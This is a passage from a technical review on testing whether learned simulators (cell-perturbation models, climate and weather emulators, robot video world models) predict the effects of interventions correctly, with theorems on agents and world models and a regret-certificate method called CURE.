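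They proposed measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the untreated one, and giving more weight to genes that respond unusually to each perturbation. On their weighted score, a perfect prediction scores 1 and predicting the average perturbed cell scores zero or less. When they retrained GEARS to minimize the weighted error, its median score on gene pairs rose from −0.07 to 0.56, close to that of the repeated experiment. The gain was smaller for genes that were not perturbed in the training data. For those genes, GEARS outperformed the average prediction when the researchers considered only the 5% of perturbations that affected the most genes.

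Miller and colleagues (2025) covered 14 datasets and 13 scores in a larger reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They kept the scores that reliably separate a good control prediction from a useless one. On these scores, deep models beat the no-change, average and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline.

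Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, answered that every score has a drawback. Measuring from the average perturbation removes the shared shift but leaves it unclear what a good baseline would be. Scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out genes that a model should have predicted would stay the same. They suggested also predicting outcomes that matter in themselves, such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract.

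Part of this dispute depends on what a biologist wants to know. The shared shift is part of the answer if the question is what a perturbation does compared with leaving the cell alone. It cannot help a biologist choose among 300 genes, because it is the same for all of them, so the replies are right to give the average no credit for that task. The additive baseline is harder to dismiss because it makes a different prediction for each pair of genes. Deep models have beaten it only in some cases, even on the scores chosen for their calibration.

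The choice of score does not explain every poor result either. Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) designed *Systema* to look beyond the shared shift, and still found that simple averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, turned this problem into a public competition. For the first competition, in 2025, it reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Teams received some of the results and predicted the rest. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* lists three scores: whether each predicted effect is closer to its own measured effect than to the others, whether the predicted set of affected genes is correct, and the average error over all genes.

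Almost every model did worse than the baseline on average error. The rules did not penalize this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores. Some teams also found that making all the predicted changes larger improved the first score. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that such transformations sometimes gave random data a better score than the top models. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a deep network with plain statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. A regression model first described in 1970 led the table for a while and finished 15th, according to its entrants in Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025).

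The organizers responded with a second prize based on seven scores and, the next year, a harder task judged on six scores. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had only measurements of unaltered cells, though they could train on any other data. This is closer to what biologists need, because many human cells are difficult or impossible to experiment on.

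The results came in November 2026. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that a team from the sequencing company Illumina won with 0.440, ahead of two independent researchers with 0.335 and the drug company Xaira with 0.326. Of the 300 genes in the test, 277 already appeared in public experiments on K562 cells. The available data therefore covered most of the interventions, but not their effects in the new cell line. The leading teams started from responses measured in other cells and adjusted them to the new ones. Xaira had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it too combined the model's output with existing experiments.

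This approach carries over what cells have in common but misses much of what distinguishes them. When experimenters turned down the same gene in different cell lines, the similarity of the responses was 0.55, compared with 0.77 to 0.89 in the predictions of ten leading models. The models also predicted too many effects. A perturbation usually changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, but the median prediction of Illumina's model, which won by a wide margin, was about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models did not yet add much to a direct measurement in another cell line.

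### Larger collections of interventions

Other recent models were trained on far more perturbation data. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) pooled experiments with different drugs, genes and methods, and reports that its model beat every baseline tested. *PerturbDiff* (2026) outperformed the other models on nearly all of 12 metrics on two very large datasets, but came second on a smaller one.

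Results on smaller collections remain mixed. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) trained models on three cell lines and tested them on a fourth. A linear model using gene descriptions from a language model reached a correlation of 0.515 with the measured changes, compared with 0.460 for the best deep model. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a simple linear baseline also outperformed all the deep variants tested. Copying the measured responses of the known perturbations that seemed most similar to the new one gave a correlation of 0.211 there. Using the true answers to pick the similar ones would have raised this to 0.592, so the existing experiments contained much of the information needed, and the difficulty was choosing which to use.

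*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, December 2026) reports the strongest result so far. CellGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind, learned from 564 million cells and, in its final training, from 15,905 perturbations. It predicts how a response differs from the average response, so it gains nothing by repeating the average. Over 32 tests on held-out data, it recovered 49% of the signal achievable given the experimental noise. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31%.

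Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to choose compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein called GPNMB, which would make the cells easier targets for engineered immune cells. The model ranked 15,000 compounds, and the researchers tested some that were absent from its training data. Several increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. The researchers measured changes in real cells, so the choice of score could not have produced these results. To show how much the model contributed, such an experiment also needs to test compounds picked by a simpler method as a baseline.

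### Imposing a warmer climate

A climate emulator is a learned model that simulates the atmosphere much faster than a physical model can. Many emulators learn from a reconstruction of the weather since about 1940 or 1979. Carbon dioxide and sea temperatures rose together over that period, so the record contains little information about the effect of either alone. It also contains no climate several degrees warmer than today's.

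Researchers test a climate emulator's response by raising the sea temperature or carbon dioxide in its input, running it for several simulated years, and comparing the resulting climate with that of a physical model given the same change. This reference climate is only as accurate as the physical model, but it does come from an intervention.

In *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) raised sea temperatures in NeuralGCM, which combines equations for large-scale air flow with learned components. The model showed some of the changes that physical models predict when the seas were 1 or 2 °C warmer, but its response departed from theirs at 4 °C. Its simulated climate also drifted in the warmed runs. In *The equilibrium response of atmospheric machine-learning models to uniform sea surface temperature warming*, Zhang and Merlis (2025)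 compared three emulators with a physical model. The emulators reproduced the change in rainfall well, but some got the warming over land or the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation wrong.

An emulator can also learn from a physical model's simulations of other climates. In *ACE2-SOM* (2024), Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained one on simulations with normal, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, each after the climate had settled. They coupled it to a simple ocean and tested it at triple carbon dioxide, a level between those used in training. It accurately reproduced the physical model's pattern of warming and change in rainfall.

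They then quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly. In the physical model, the ocean delays the warming for years, but the emulator's atmosphere jumped towards its final, hot state far too quickly, violating the conservation of energy. This probably happened because quadrupled carbon dioxide had always appeared with an already hot climate in the training data, so the emulator could learn that the two go together without learning that the gas causes the warming slowly. The test with tripled carbon dioxide could not reveal this problem because the climate had already settled in that test too.

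### Withholding the strongest storms

Another kind of test measures whether a model can forecast extreme events that were removed from its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, a weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015, with and without category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. They then tested them on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

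The researchers changed the training data here, not the atmosphere. The test storms arose naturally, and the correct answer is what happened next. A model could pass by extrapolating well from weaker storms and still be wrong about how a warmer sea would affect any of the test storms.

A version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms from anywhere in the world could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, although it was about as accurate as the other versions on global weather overall. Versions trained without the strong storms of only one ocean basin, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, had some skill in that basin, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

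## What passing or failing a test proves

An intervention test covers a limited number of interventions, and people who use a model that passes usually want to know whether it will also be right about untested ones. The strongest results on this question are theorems about agents (systems that choose actions), and the conditions of these theorems are much harder to meet than those of any ordinary test.

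### Recovering a causal model from choices

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a decision after an intervention has changed its environment. The agent's regret is how far its average payoff falls short of the best possible. The paper proves that if regret stays low across a large enough set of interventions, an observer who knows the payoffs can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The reconstruction is exact if regret is zero, but when there is a little regret, the errors grow in proportion to it and weak causal links may be missing.

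In an invented example of how the proof works, an agent gets a payoff of 1 for carrying an umbrella on a rainy day or leaving it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. Rain follows on 80% of days when someone sets the air pressure low and on 10% of days when someone sets it high, but the observer doesn't know these figures. The agent takes the umbrella when told that the pressure will be set low. The observer learns from this only that the chance of rain is then above one half.

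To find the number, the observer mixes two interventions. The pressure is set low with probability q, and otherwise the day is forced to be dry. The chance of rain is then 0.8q, so the best choice switches when 0.8q reaches 0.5. The observer tries different values of q, sees the switch at 0.625, and calculates 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Mixing high pressure with forced rain gives the other figure, 10%, in the same way. Since the two figures differ, pressure affects rain. If the observer had set a barometer's dial instead, both settings would have given the same chance of rain. The observer can therefore use the choices to distinguish pressure from the barometer, although both predict rain in passive records.

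The full proof starts with the direct causes of the payoff and works back to their causes. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret choices after any such intervention.

None of this contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem, because an agent's good choices after many interventions contain information about interventions. The agent's ability to learn the causal model still depends on whether its training data and built-in assumptions determine the effects of interventions.

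### How much the agent has to get right

The 2024 theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the environment. That holds for carrying an umbrella or labelling a picture, but not for a robot, which acts to change its environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which intervention took place. This makes the agent's task easier, so the result covers agents that succeed without being told. But in a real test, telling the agent about the intervention can be difficult, as it was with the simulated supermarket customers.

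The hardest condition to meet is the number of interventions. The agent must do well under every mixture of "local" interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others. A yes-or-no variable has four local interventions: leaving it alone, setting it to yes, setting it to no, and reversing it. Ten such variables have 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million, before counting mixtures. *What-If World*, by comparison, has 319 pairs of prompts.

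Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with fewer interventions must still have learned part of the causal model. But that part may not settle the next question a user asks. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical system that has learned exactly how two treatments, here called A and B, affect its patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a healthy value. Two causal models fit everything the system has learned. Their rules give these rates of good outcomes:

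| | Ordinary patients, A | Ordinary patients, B | With the second drug, A | With the second drug, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

A system that relied on either model would pass any test of the two treatments on ordinary patients. With the second drug, a system that relied on one model would choose B, and a system that relied on the other would choose A.

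The test results still limit B's advantage with the second drug to between −40 and +80 percentage points, according to the bounds that Bellot and colleagues derive. The width of this range is 2(1 − P(z)), where P(z) is the share of ordinary patients who already have the healthy blood pressure, 40% in this example. If the share were 90%, the range would be only 20 points wide. A passed test is therefore better evidence about a further intervention if it sets a variable to a value that was already common.

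### Agents that reach distant goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem for agents that act many times to reach a goal. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must reach it at least 72% of the time.

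Suppose the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, at depth 51 and √(0.5/450), or about 0.033, at depth 501. Even an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.9 reaches 0.105 at depth 451, so longer goals can make up for poor reliability.

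The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an accident that follows an action once in a thousand times, the possible error at depth 501 is about 0.002, twice the accident's probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the accident can happen.

The proof again uses the point where an agent's choice switches. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. Before pulling it ten times, the agent must commit to one of two results: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The best agent chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. We can infer from that switch that the lever works between about 65% and 74% of the time, and more attempts would narrow the range.

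Agents with only immediate goals don't need such a model. If the goal is to have the door open at the next step, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to open it. If that action is pulling a lever, the agent will pull it whether the lever works 5% or 95% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that useful limits on the transition probabilities can't be derived from such an agent's choices. Many intervention tests resemble this case because they check only whether a model picks the better action. The invented clinic simulator that predicted a gain of 30 points instead of 10 would pass such a test.

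Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula, so the theorem's worst-case condition may be stricter than necessary, at least in small environments. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the theorem that needs only low average regret over a set of test goals and also covers agents that choose partly at random.

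### When the agent cannot see everything

The 2025 theorem avoids the clinic's problem by assuming full observation, meaning that the visible state contains everything, apart from chance, that affects what happens next. In the clinic, that would include severity. No hidden factor can then influence both the action and its result, so the probability of the next state given an action is the same as its probability when someone sets that action.

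*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example in which a lever operates a door. The door's position determines both a light and a reward, so an agent may wrongly conclude that the light causes the reward. Once the agent takes the door's position into account, the light no longer helps it predict the reward. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their learned simulators. With full observation, a simulator without a causal graph did as well in unfamiliar conditions as one with the graph. With partial observation, the correct graph limited how far errors spread.

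Nayebi makes the assumption explicit by including the largest gap between the two probabilities as a term in the error bound. When the clinic's records leave out severity, that gap is 12 percentage points. An agent could bet perfectly on further records of this kind and still be 12 points wrong about the result of treating everyone.

Partial observation also makes an agent's choices less informative. Nayebi proved that bets for or against an event do not generally determine its probability, since an agent would make the same bet at 60% as at 90%. The remedy is to have the agent choose between the event and lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries that pay out 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95% of the time, the best agent prefers a 70% event to seven of them. A tester could use the same method to learn the size of a predicted effect from a system that only makes choices.

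*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to partial observation for failure rates below one half. The theorem applies even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent can reach such a goal by making the right first choice and then moving at random, though it can never tell that it succeeded. Making that first choice requires the true probabilities, which the agent could not have learned from anything it sees. When goals refer to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The extension is mathematically sound but has limited relevance to agents that learn from their own observations.

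### One transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that no realistic agent is good at everything. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and bases its actions only on the current state and the goal, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore use goals whose best success rate depends on a single transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, with δ below one half, the error for that transition is at most

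1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.043 at depth 51, much better than the earlier 0.105. At depth 501 it gives 0.032, almost the same as the earlier 0.033, because the second term does not shrink as goals get deeper.

In a maze of 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions the agent had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions it had failed. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the best route but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. A result for each transition is closer to what a user needs than a single score for the whole model. But the procedure requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so it cannot replace measuring what the action does.

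### Recoverable information and the model in use

These theorems show that an observer can compute a model of the environment from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that this does not prove that the agent uses such a model, for example to plan.

In principle, an agent could consist of an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history. An observer could work out the transition probabilities from the table, although the agent only looks up entries and never calculates a probability. The objection that no real agent could store such a table works only if the test goals are new to the agent. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the proof needs only about n goals for each transition, and a short table could hold those if the agent's developers knew them in advance.

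How an agent produces its choices makes little practical difference for goals and interventions it has already mastered. It matters when a user gives the agent a new kind of task, because knowledge that an observer could extract may not help the agent there. Experiments that edit a network's internal activity, like those on Othello and Manhattan, are better evidence that the network uses its knowledge than its choices alone. They can also reveal when an agent has learned an accurate model but plans badly with it.

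No benchmark for language models or video generators comes close to meeting the theorems' conditions. Passing one shows that the model correctly predicted the effects it tested. If a model relying on a particular correlation would have failed the same questions, the pass also rules out that correlation as the explanation. A tester can read a learned simulator's predictions directly, without needing a theorem to recover them, but each prediction covers only one action in one situation.

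### Four explanations of a failure

A failed test is also open to interpretation. An accurate causal model is enough to work out good choices, but a system may have learned one without applying it to the question. In *What-If World*, one generator showed a car stopping on snow in about the same distance as on a dry road. If repeated runs give the same result and people agree with the judge, the result has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

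The input may not have conveyed the intervention. Here the snow was visible, so the tester should next check whether the car braked equally hard in both videos. With a language model, the tester can ask about facts the intervention could not have changed, such as what a customer paid last time. If those answers change, the model has taken the prompt as evidence about a different situation. The test is then worth repeating with a clearer input, such as a numerical braking command or a description of the experiment. The new input must not give away the result.

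A model may fail a test because its training data has few or no examples of the case. If it fails on hard braking on snow, for example, the tester can count the recordings of that combination, then try gentle braking on snow and hard braking on a dry road. If the combination is rare in the data and the model gets the other two cases right, missing data is the likely cause. Retraining a copy of the model with the missing cases added is a stronger check, the reverse of removing strong storms from a weather model's training data.

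A model may also have learned the effect but not used it in that context. To check, the tester removes or changes other parts of the input without adding information about the effect. Xun, for example, removed the observational records from a network's input. For the video generator, the tester could remove the traffic from the first frame, in case a car close ahead had determined where the braking car stopped.

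An agent can also fail a test because it plans poorly. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail their test, because the bad behavior could come from either the planning or the model. Asking the agent to predict the result of each action, instead of choosing one, helps separate the two. If the agent predicts the results correctly but still chooses the wrong action, that suggests the planning is at fault.

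The remaining explanation is that the model never learned the effect. A tester can check this by supplying the missing knowledge and seeing whether performance improves. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) takes this approach, giving some agents only recorded sequences of events, others causal links recovered from interventions, and others the true causal structure. If only the last group succeeds, the recovered links were probably wrong or incomplete. If that group also fails, the problem is at least partly in how the agents use the structure.

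If a model passes only after being told the effect, it may have lacked that knowledge, or it may have learned the effect and needed a reminder to use it. The tester should therefore try changing the context first. If that makes no difference but supplying the effect does, the model probably lacked the knowledge. The developers then need to ask whether the training data could have taught it. If it couldn't, someone has to run the experiment or find a justified assumption that determines the effect.

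## Choosing actions with a learned simulator

People who choose actions with a learned simulator rarely have a test result for every candidate. They use a planner, a program that simulates each candidate action one or more times, scores these simulated runs, called rollouts, and chooses the action with the highest average score.

### Why the search finds the simulator's errors

Choosing the action with the highest predicted score favors actions that the simulator overrates. Suppose a robot has many ways to grip a cup, each of which works half the time, and the simulator's predicted success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With ten grips to choose from, the highest prediction averages about 65%. With 100 grips, it averages about 75%, but the chosen grip still works only half the time. If the errors are larger for actions that are rare in the training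 data, the search will tend to choose those actions.

Running more rollouts reduces only the error that comes from chance. Suppose a careful grip succeeds 70% of the time and a careless one 30%, but the simulator shows the careless grip succeeding 80% of the time. With ten rollouts of each grip, the planner picks the careless one about 70% of the time. With 1,000 rollouts of each, it picks the careless one almost every time, because the averages are now very close to the simulator's success rates, and its rate for the careless grip is wrong.

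*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* measured these effects in a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a block towards a target. Most training clips showed a default action. Clips with other actions made up 0.5% of the data in the low-support version, 5% with partial support and 25% with high support. The paper scales regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average. With partial support, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 lowered an ordinary simulator's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. With low support, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77, and averaging 16 rollouts per action instead of using one still left it above 0.68.

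### Bounding the regret

The same paper, from November 2026, proposes a method called CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore) for deciding when to trust a simulator's choice and what to do otherwise. It starts from a bound on the regret of a policy π:

Reg(π) ≤ ε · ‖α_π* − α_π‖ + E[û(x, a*) − û_π(x)].

Here a* is the best action in situation x, and π* is the policy that always takes it. The predicted score of an action is û(x, a), and û_π(x) is the average predicted score of the actions π takes. The model error ε is the root-mean-square error of the predicted scores over the training data, excluding any error shared by all actions in a situation, which cannot change their order. The weight α_π(x, a) is how often π takes an action divided by how often the recorded behavior took it. The distance between the two sets of weights measures support, and is large when the policies differ on actions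 that are rare in the data.

The last term is the predicted score of a* minus that of the policy. It cannot be positive for a planner that always takes the action with the highest predicted score. CURE's main planner also favours commonly recorded actions, so it can choose an action with a lower predicted score.

In a single situation where the planner always takes action a, the distance is √(1/p + 1/p*), where p and p* are the shares of clips that contain a and the best action a*. Suppose the error is 0.02 and the planner's action appears in 40% of clips. If the best action appears in 10% of clips, the first term of the bound is 0.02 × √(2.5 + 10) ≈ 0.07. If it appears in 0.5%, the term is 0.02 × √(2.5 + 200) ≈ 0.28. The term is larger when the best action is rare because an error that is small on average over all the clips can be large on an action that few of them contain.

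### The certificate

Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so CURE compares the planner with each fixed action b instead:

Cert_b = E[û_π(x) − û(x, b)] − ε̂ · ‖α̂_b − α̂_π‖.

The first term is the planner's predicted advantage over always taking b, and the second is an allowance for model error and limited data coverage. The hats mark estimates. The researchers estimate the model error by comparing predicted scores with real ones on clips held back from training. The simulator passes if Cert_b is above −τ for every action b, where τ is a small tolerance.

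Suppose the planner in the last example has a predicted advantage of 0.10 over b. If b appears in 10% of clips, the certificate is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03. If b appears in 0.5%, it is 0.10 − 0.28 = −0.18, which fails at a tolerance of 0.05. Beating every fixed action is a modest standard because the best action may differ between situations, so CURE also calculates the certificate for single decisions.

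### Reweight, run more rollouts or collect data

CURE first trains three versions of the simulator on the same data. One uses ordinary training, and another gives extra weight to rarely recorded actions. The third continues the reweighted training, focusing on the actions the planner takes. If any version passes, the engineers keep the one whose weakest certificate is highest.

If none passes, the engineers look for actions with too little support. They compare how often an action would appear if all actions were equally common with how often it does appear, and cap this ratio at M. For n training clips and |B| possible actions, the shortfall for action b in situation x is

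d(x, b) = n · max(0, 1/(|B| · M) − π̂_b(b | x)),

where π̂_b(b | x) is the estimated share of clips with that action. With 10,000 clips, ten actions and a cap of 5, every action needs a share of 1/50, or 2%. An action seen in 0.5% of clips has a ratio of 10%/0.5% = 20 and needs 10,000 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 150 more clips. An action that nobody ever took needs 200, and one with a share of 2% or more needs none. If the budget is too small to fill every gap, the engineers draw new clips in proportion to the shortfalls, carry out those actions, and retrain.

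Once a version has passed, the planner decides whether to run more rollouts by listing, for each situation, the actions whose predicted scores are within 2ε̂ of the best. If only one action is on the list, the planner takes it. If the list includes a poorly supported action, the engineers collect data on that action. Otherwise the planner doubles the number of rollouts and adds more well-supported candidates, repeating this until one action remains or the computing budget runs out.

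### How well the method worked

In the simulated pushing task, 22% of decisions passed the certificate, with an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the same share of decisions was selected by a standard measure of picture accuracy, the selected decisions had a higher regret (0.49) than the others (0.26). Some of the certificate's success came from distinguishing well-trained simulators from poor ones. The rank correlation between certificate and regret weakened from −0.67 over all decisions to −0.40 among the decisions of a single simulator. Within a single simulator, picture accuracy had almost no relation to regret.

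The table shows average regret over four tasks, including one with real robot video. The "cautious ensemble" method trains ten simulators and scores each action by a low estimate of its value.

| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulator | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Reweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More rollouts only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
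| New data only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Cautious ensemble | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

New data helped most when support was low, but the choice of data also mattered. In the pushing task, 300 clips chosen by the shortfall rule cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number of clips from the original behavior cut it only to 0.38, as did clips of the actions the simulator was most uncertain about. Spreading the clips evenly over all actions did nearly as well as the shortfall rule, at 0.31, because almost every action lacked data.

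These tests covered single choices, each followed by one video, but not plans in which the robot chooses again after seeing the result. In the task with real video, nobody could carry out the actions the robot had not taken, so a separate model scored them.

### Hidden confounders can pass the certificate

CURE assumes that the records contain every factor that influenced both the action and its result. If one is missing, the wrong choice can pass the certificate test. In the invented clinic, a simulator trained without the severity column predicts 72% recovery without the drug and 58% with it. Those figures match held-back records perfectly, so the estimated error is zero. Half the patients got the drug, so both choices have ample support in the records. The certificate for withholding the drug is therefore 0.72 − 0.58 − 0 = 0.14, which clearly passes, although withholding it from everyone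 would lower recovery by 10 points.

Taking new actions according to the shortfall rule would help reveal the mistake. But CURE calls for new data only when a certificate fails or the leading actions are too close to separate, and it would not do so here.

### How debiased training works

Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, describe the training method behind CURE's reweighted simulators, which they call ADIGen. It first learns a preliminary model of outcomes and a set of weights from one part of the data. It then trains the final generator on another part, using the loss

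weight × (loss on the real outcome − loss on preliminary outcomes) + loss on preliminary outcomes.

The last term trains the generator on the outcomes that the preliminary model predicts for the actions of interest. The first term uses real outcomes to correct that model's mistakes, giving more weight to actions that are rare in the records.

The same correction works for a simple average. Suppose a poor preliminary model of the clinic predicts 60% recovery on the drug for every patient. The 100 treated mild cases each get a weight of 5 and the 400 treated severe cases each get 1.25, so each group stands for 500 patients. The mild cases did 30 points better than predicted and the severe cases 10 points worse. The corrected estimate is 60% + ½ × 30 − ½ × 10 = 70%, which is the true recovery rate if everyone took the drug. If the preliminary model had been right and the weights wrong, the real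 outcomes would have matched its predictions on average in each group, and the estimate would also have been 70%. Statisticians call an estimate doubly robust if it is right when either the model or the weights are right. In ADIGen's error bound, the errors in the weights and in the preliminary model appear as a product, so the bias is small if either error is small enough.

Dividing by an estimate of how often an action occurs can give unstable weights. If an action's true share is 0.5% and the estimate is 0.25%, the weight is twice what it should be. ADIGen instead learns the weight function α directly, by minimizing the average of α² over the recorded actions minus twice the average of α over the actions of interest. The α that minimizes this is each action's frequency among the actions of interest divided by its frequency among the recorded actions.

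Kim and colleagues give proofs but no experiments, and they assume that the records cover the relevant actions well enough. CURE's experiments are consistent with the need for this coverage. In the pushing task with partial support, reweighting cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and focusing training on the planner's own actions cut it to 0.14. With low support, regret stayed at 0.72 to 0.73 in all three versions. Reweighting can also increase regret, because large weights magnify chance variation in a few clips. In a task where a robot arm pushes a block by contact, reweighting raised regret at both partial and high support.

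### Ranking policies and predicting their success

Robot engineers often need to choose between whole policies, each of which reacts to what the robot's cameras show. To test a policy in a learned simulator, they give the policy a starting picture, feed its action to the simulator, show the policy the picture the simulator generates, and repeat. Errors can build up, because the policy reacts to any mistake in a generated picture as if it were real.

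In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) compared such predictions with results in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. They tested the OpenVLA policy unchanged and with three amounts of random noise added to its actions. The first row averages their results for four groups of tasks.

| Policy | Success rate in LIBERO | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
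| No added noise | 67% | 42% |
| Little noise | 9% | 50% |
| More noise | 6% | 28% |
| Most noise | 0% | 12% |

The simulator ranked the three noisy policies correctly but greatly overestimated their success rates. It underestimated the success rate of the original policy, whose behavior was in the training data. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the simulator preserves rankings, but this holds only among the noisy policies. The simulator predicted a higher success rate for a noisy policy that succeeds 9% of the time than for the original, which succeeds 67% of the time. This reversal could be chance, since the 50% figure has a standard error of 15 points, but the predictions clearly fail to show how much better the original policy is.

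A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several policies, but deciding whether that policy is good enough to use, or worth a higher cost, requires knowing its actual success rate. A high correlation between predicted and actual success rates does not guarantee that the predictions are accurate. For example, a simulator that always predicted 50% plus half the true rate would have a correlation of 1, yet it would predict a 50% success rate for a policy that never succeeds.

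Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, found a similar pattern when they tested successive versions of several policies. Simulators without the paper's corrective training overrated success, especially for weak policies, which made the gaps between policies look smaller. They also moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the training data. One policy's success rate fell by 68 points in the physics simulator, but the uncorrected learned simulator predicted a fall of only 24, which made the policy look far more robust than it was.

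### Repairing the simulators

One fix is to record more varied behavior, including failures. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, had a robot play with objects for 30 hours, sometimes overnight without supervision. A vision-language model generated tasks from images of the scene, varying the wording to produce different behavior. A general-purpose robot policy attempted the tasks, with many missed grasps, slips and collisions. The researchers ran each of 18 policies 20 times on a real robot and 50 times in the learned simulator, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.88. Simulators trained on human demonstrations often showed success after actions that had failed. Because 20 real trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate, even a perfect simulator would not have reached a correlation of 1.

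Adding failures from a physics simulator to the training data can also help. In *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), this raised the correlation between predicted and real success rates from 0.93 to 0.95 over three policies and four tasks. More usefully, the predicted success rate for a policy that never succeeds fell from 18% to 11%, according to a line fitted through the results. These correlations pool four tasks, so they partly reflect the difference between easy and hard tasks, which does not help an engineer choose between policies for one task.

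In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on altered actions without running a robot. They shifted the end points of recorded movements and had the simulator generate video of what would follow. No real video of these altered movements existed, so another model, trained on human labels, scored the results for visible faults, such as an object rising after the gripper had missed it. The training cut the share of videos with faulty interactions from 48% to 6%, as judged by people who did not know which simulator had made each video. However, as with the braking cars in *What-If World*, a video without visible faults can still show the wrong result.

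Li and colleagues also compared predicted success rates with those in a physics simulator, using 240 attempts by four policies. DreamTrue's rates were off by 7.1 percentage points on average, while those of Ctrl-World, an earlier simulator, were off by 12.9. DreamTrue wrongly showed success in 12 of the 144 failed attempts, compared with 26 for Ctrl-World. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World differ in more than their training on altered actions, so the comparison does not show how much that training contributed. Both received the complete list of actions from each attempt, so the policies never had to react to generated pictures.

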